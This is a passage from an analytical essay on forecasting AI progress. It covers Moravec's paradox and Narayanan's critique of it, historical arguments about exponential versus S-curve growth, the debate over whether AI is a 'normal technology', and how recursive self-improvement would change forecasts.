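Whether a method transfers to other tasks seems to have little to do with how accurately forecasters dated its success. Chess has one of the best forecast dates in the table, and Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. The method behind language models carried over to law, programming and mathematics, and most of the experts Hanson asked did not expect it. Transferability does affect how much we can learn from one success about the next task. A single task like chess is easier to date because it is easy to measure, but an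 accurate date for it is little help in predicting anything else.

### Moravec's paradox

Forecasters also had trouble predicting the order in which machines would master tasks. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move around as well as a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

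His explanation was evolution. Our ancestors had about a billion years to get good at sensing the world and moving through it, so we do both without noticing the effort. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". It feels hard, he argued, because we haven't mastered it yet. Goldfeder and colleagues add that the abilities most natural to us are the ones our survival depended on, and those aren't necessarily the simplest.

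This helps explain why early milestones misled people. It is natural to rank chess as much harder than picking up a pawn, because a grandmaster has studied for years and a three-year-old can pick up a pawn. That ranking works quite well for people, since anyone who can play like Kasparov can also see the board and move the pieces. Deep Blue, however, needed a person to move its pieces. Forecasters who saw machines succeed at tasks that are hard for people thought only the easy tasks remained, but many of those turned out to be harder for machines.

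The online essay *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes two versions of the paradox. Moravec probably meant that reasoning takes little computation and perception takes a great deal. The looser modern version is that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. Only the first version connects with his hardware curve, because if seeing needs far more computation than chess, machines should learn to see later, once computers are cheap enough.

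The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan attacks the looser version in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. To do so, researchers would have to sort tasks into four groups, for which he gives examples like these:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, noughts and crosses | Playing football |
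| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers pay little attention to the top left, because those tasks are dull, or to the bottom right, because they can make no progress there. Suppose each of the four groups held 100 tasks. Whether a task was hard for people would then be unrelated to whether it was hard for machines. But if you left out the top left and the bottom right, every remaining task would fit the paradox.

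That is a good objection to the paradox as a law about all tasks, but a weaker one to the explanation of why milestones misled people, because forecasters choose their milestones from the same two interesting groups. Nobody proposed judging the brightness of a picture as a test of intelligence. Among the tasks people did propose, difficulty for humans was a poor guide to the order in which machines mastered them.

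Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for us and hard for machines until around 2012, when AI became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan takes this as evidence that the paradox can't predict breakthroughs. He also says that most of the scientific ideas already existed in the 1980s, and that progress was delayed until researchers used graphics chips, which can do huge numbers of calculations at once. This history counts against the looser version of the paradox but fits Moravec's own version fairly well, since he thought computers needed more power before they could see.

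*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) tries to make the evolutionary explanation measurable. It proposes that people differ a lot at tasks evolution has not perfected, such as advanced mathematics, and only a little at tasks it has, such as using the sense of touch. Tasks with a large spread in human performance should therefore be easier to automate. Researchers could check this, but the spread can be small for other reasons. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a lamp is on because the task is simple, and a cheap sensor can do it too.

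### How far the paradox holds for current systems

The paradox still holds for housework. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that AI can pass medical licensing exams and write software, while the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), the best robot systems could take an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" and follow a series of steps in an unfamiliar but controlled room. They still did badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events.

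That may not last long. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, who doesn't expect full automation until about 2040, thinks AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. Jack Clark of Anthropic predicts that two-legged robots will begin doing useful work alongside tradespeople in April 2028. Both forecasts have dates and fairly clear thresholds, so they will be easy to check.

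Conversation no longer fits the paradox. Small talk is easy for almost everyone and was hard for machines for decades, but interrogators now mistake a language model for a person. Other tasks never fitted it. *Metis AI* (2026) gives the example of an oncologist who looks at the same scans and lab results as an AI classifier. It argues that the oncologist's work resists automation as much as surgery does, although it involves no physical skill, because it depends on practical knowledge of people and circumstances that nobody can fully write down. This work is hard for both people and machines, so the boundary between work that machines can do and work that resists automation can fall within office work.

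Narayanan prefers to ask whether a task is closed, meaning it has exact rules, or open. Chess is closed, so a program gets instant feedback on millions of games, but nobody can judge millions of legal arguments that quickly. This distinction fits the order in which computers mastered arithmetic, chess and Go. It also fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came ten months after Narayanan's essay, because a computer could check the proof line by line.

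The idea that machines first master tasks with exact rules fits conversation badly. Conversation has no such rules, yet machines learned it before they learned to fold a shirt. The likely reason is that people have written an enormous amount of text, but there are very few recordings of what a hand feels when it pulls a sleeve straight. Machines seem to do well where they can get either quick, reliable feedback or a huge supply of examples. Neither depends on how hard people find the task, so a forecaster should probably check for these before asking how clever a person would have to be to do it.

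### Disagreements about history

Looking at what made each task easy or hard still leaves the question of which past developments AI most resembles. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about AI's future mostly disagree about the history of technology. They call those who expect AGI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". In their view the two camps give different answers to three questions:

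- Can a machine be intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
- How far back should a forecaster look, and how far ahead?
- Does technology grow exponentially, grow steadily or run down?

For the last question, they compare how fast obstacles appear with how fast innovations overcome them. If obstacles appear faster, progress stagnates. If the two rates are equal, progress continues steadily. If innovations come faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is something like the singularity.

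Their best historical example is Henry Adams, an American historian who noticed how regularly coal output doubled and generalized this into a law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Stripe's letter dates the singularity to January 2026, which would make Adams almost exactly right, but coal output in 1909 was no evidence about computer chips.

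Sceptics also extrapolate from curves. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, thinks Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve, which eventually levels off, for endless exponential growth. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the US figure at about 92% and still rising. Modis had described his forecast as notional, so the miss counts only slightly against him, but it shows that predicting when growth will stop can be as hard as predicting that it will continue.

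They also cite a finding that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. If so, society has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the same pace, a sixteenfold increase over 52 years. That is a strong reason to expect a slowdown as long as the researchers are people, who take decades to raise and train, but a much weaker one if companies can copy AI researchers onto new computers.

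Fisher and Severini seem right that a forecaster can't tell from data alone which curve to draw beyond the last point. They go too far when they suggest that the central questions may never have full answers and don't depend on technical matters. Whether AI speeds up AI research is a technical matter, and METR has begun to measure it. Someone who expects obstacles to outweigh this effect should become less confident if the speed-up at Anthropic continues for several years.

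They also argue that believing AGI is coming can help bring it about, because companies and governments that believe this will race to build it first. Unlike an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of AGI can affect the outcome by raising money. This applies to any date in the table.

### Is AI an ordinary technology?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the effects on the economy and society to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam with electric power.

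Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they compare it to the Industrial Revolution, so they don't mean that its effects will be small. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect these effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, and that a disappointing new model shouldn't persuade anyone of their view.

Calculators fit this class of slowly adopted technologies well, since the Arithmometer took half a century to come into wide use. Offices took that long to adopt a machine that already worked, but Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine could qualify before anyone used it outside a laboratory. The history of electricity is therefore better evidence about when superintelligence would change ordinary life than about when it will arrive.

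Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that wording, because they regard superintelligence in its usual sense as incoherent. They think we should watch power instead, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people's power comes largely from their tools. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with a joke that it is hard to say whether a long thin snake is bigger than a person, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is. This is a fair reply for extreme cases, but it helps less with a system that, like the snake, is ahead on some measures and behind on others, such as one that proves theorems but can't fold a towel.

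The two sides even disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They also cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases, as a reason for careful institutions to adopt AI slowly. AI Futures Project replies that careful institutions don't determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospital to buy anything. Both can be right, because doctors can start using a chatbot immediately even if their hospital's procedures stay the same for ten years. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) described people's use of generative AI as so normal that it was boring.

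The political scientist Henry Farrell, as summarised by Sahay (2026) in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, instead classes AI with markets and bureaucracies, as a social technology that reduces a complicated society to something people can use. A market combines knowledge that no single person has, and its price for tin can be more accurate than any individual's estimate. Yet few people call a market a superintelligence, for much the same reason they don't call a calculator one. If AI belongs with markets, asking when it will overtake a human mind may be the wrong question. The comparison would be less convincing for an AI that made and carried out its own plans.

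### A machine that can do research

The main reply to all these comparisons is that no earlier technology could do the research needed to improve itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, compares an AI that develops its own successor to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head without outside help. Clark says this class of technology "has never existed before" and could arrive within two years. AI Futures Project expects a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years of its 2025 essay, and thinks it would overturn most claims about what AI can't do.

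People have long used machine tools to make machine tools and computers to design computers, so the break with the past is less sharp than this suggests. But people still had to come up with the improvements. A machine that could come up with them too would be importantly different, because the shortage of human researchers would no longer limit the pace of improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI progress come from outside the AI system. AlphaZero learned chess in hours because it could play against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Testing drugs and economic policies also requires experiments on real people, and an AI can't avoid those experiments by improving its own design.

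AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need twenty years of driving data. This argument works fairly well for self-driving cars but not for drug trials, because a trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years however clever the researcher is. Self-improvement could therefore go very fast in software and mathematics while medical researchers still had to wait for trial results.

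The two sides have moved slightly closer. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the comparison with normal technology holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks it. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, made "eerily accurate" predictions in 2021 about the technology of 2026. They found his predictions about its social effects mostly wrong, as he has conceded. This evidence comes from one forecaster and one essay, but it fits their view that a machine's abilities are easier to predict than what people will do with it.

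If self-improving AI belongs to no earlier class of technology, the forty years of electrification no longer count against an early date, but no past case supports one either, and the forecaster has to rely on a model of how the self-improvement loop would work. Most people will be unsure whether AI belongs to an earlier class and should weigh both possibilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives superintelligence a 5% chance within ten years if AI behaves like earlier technologies, and a 60% chance if AI can take over its own research. Her overall estimate is 10.5% if she thinks the second description is 10% likely, and 32.5% if she thinks it is 50% likely. Two people can therefore agree about the history of electricity and about what a self-improving machine would do, and still disagree widely about the date.
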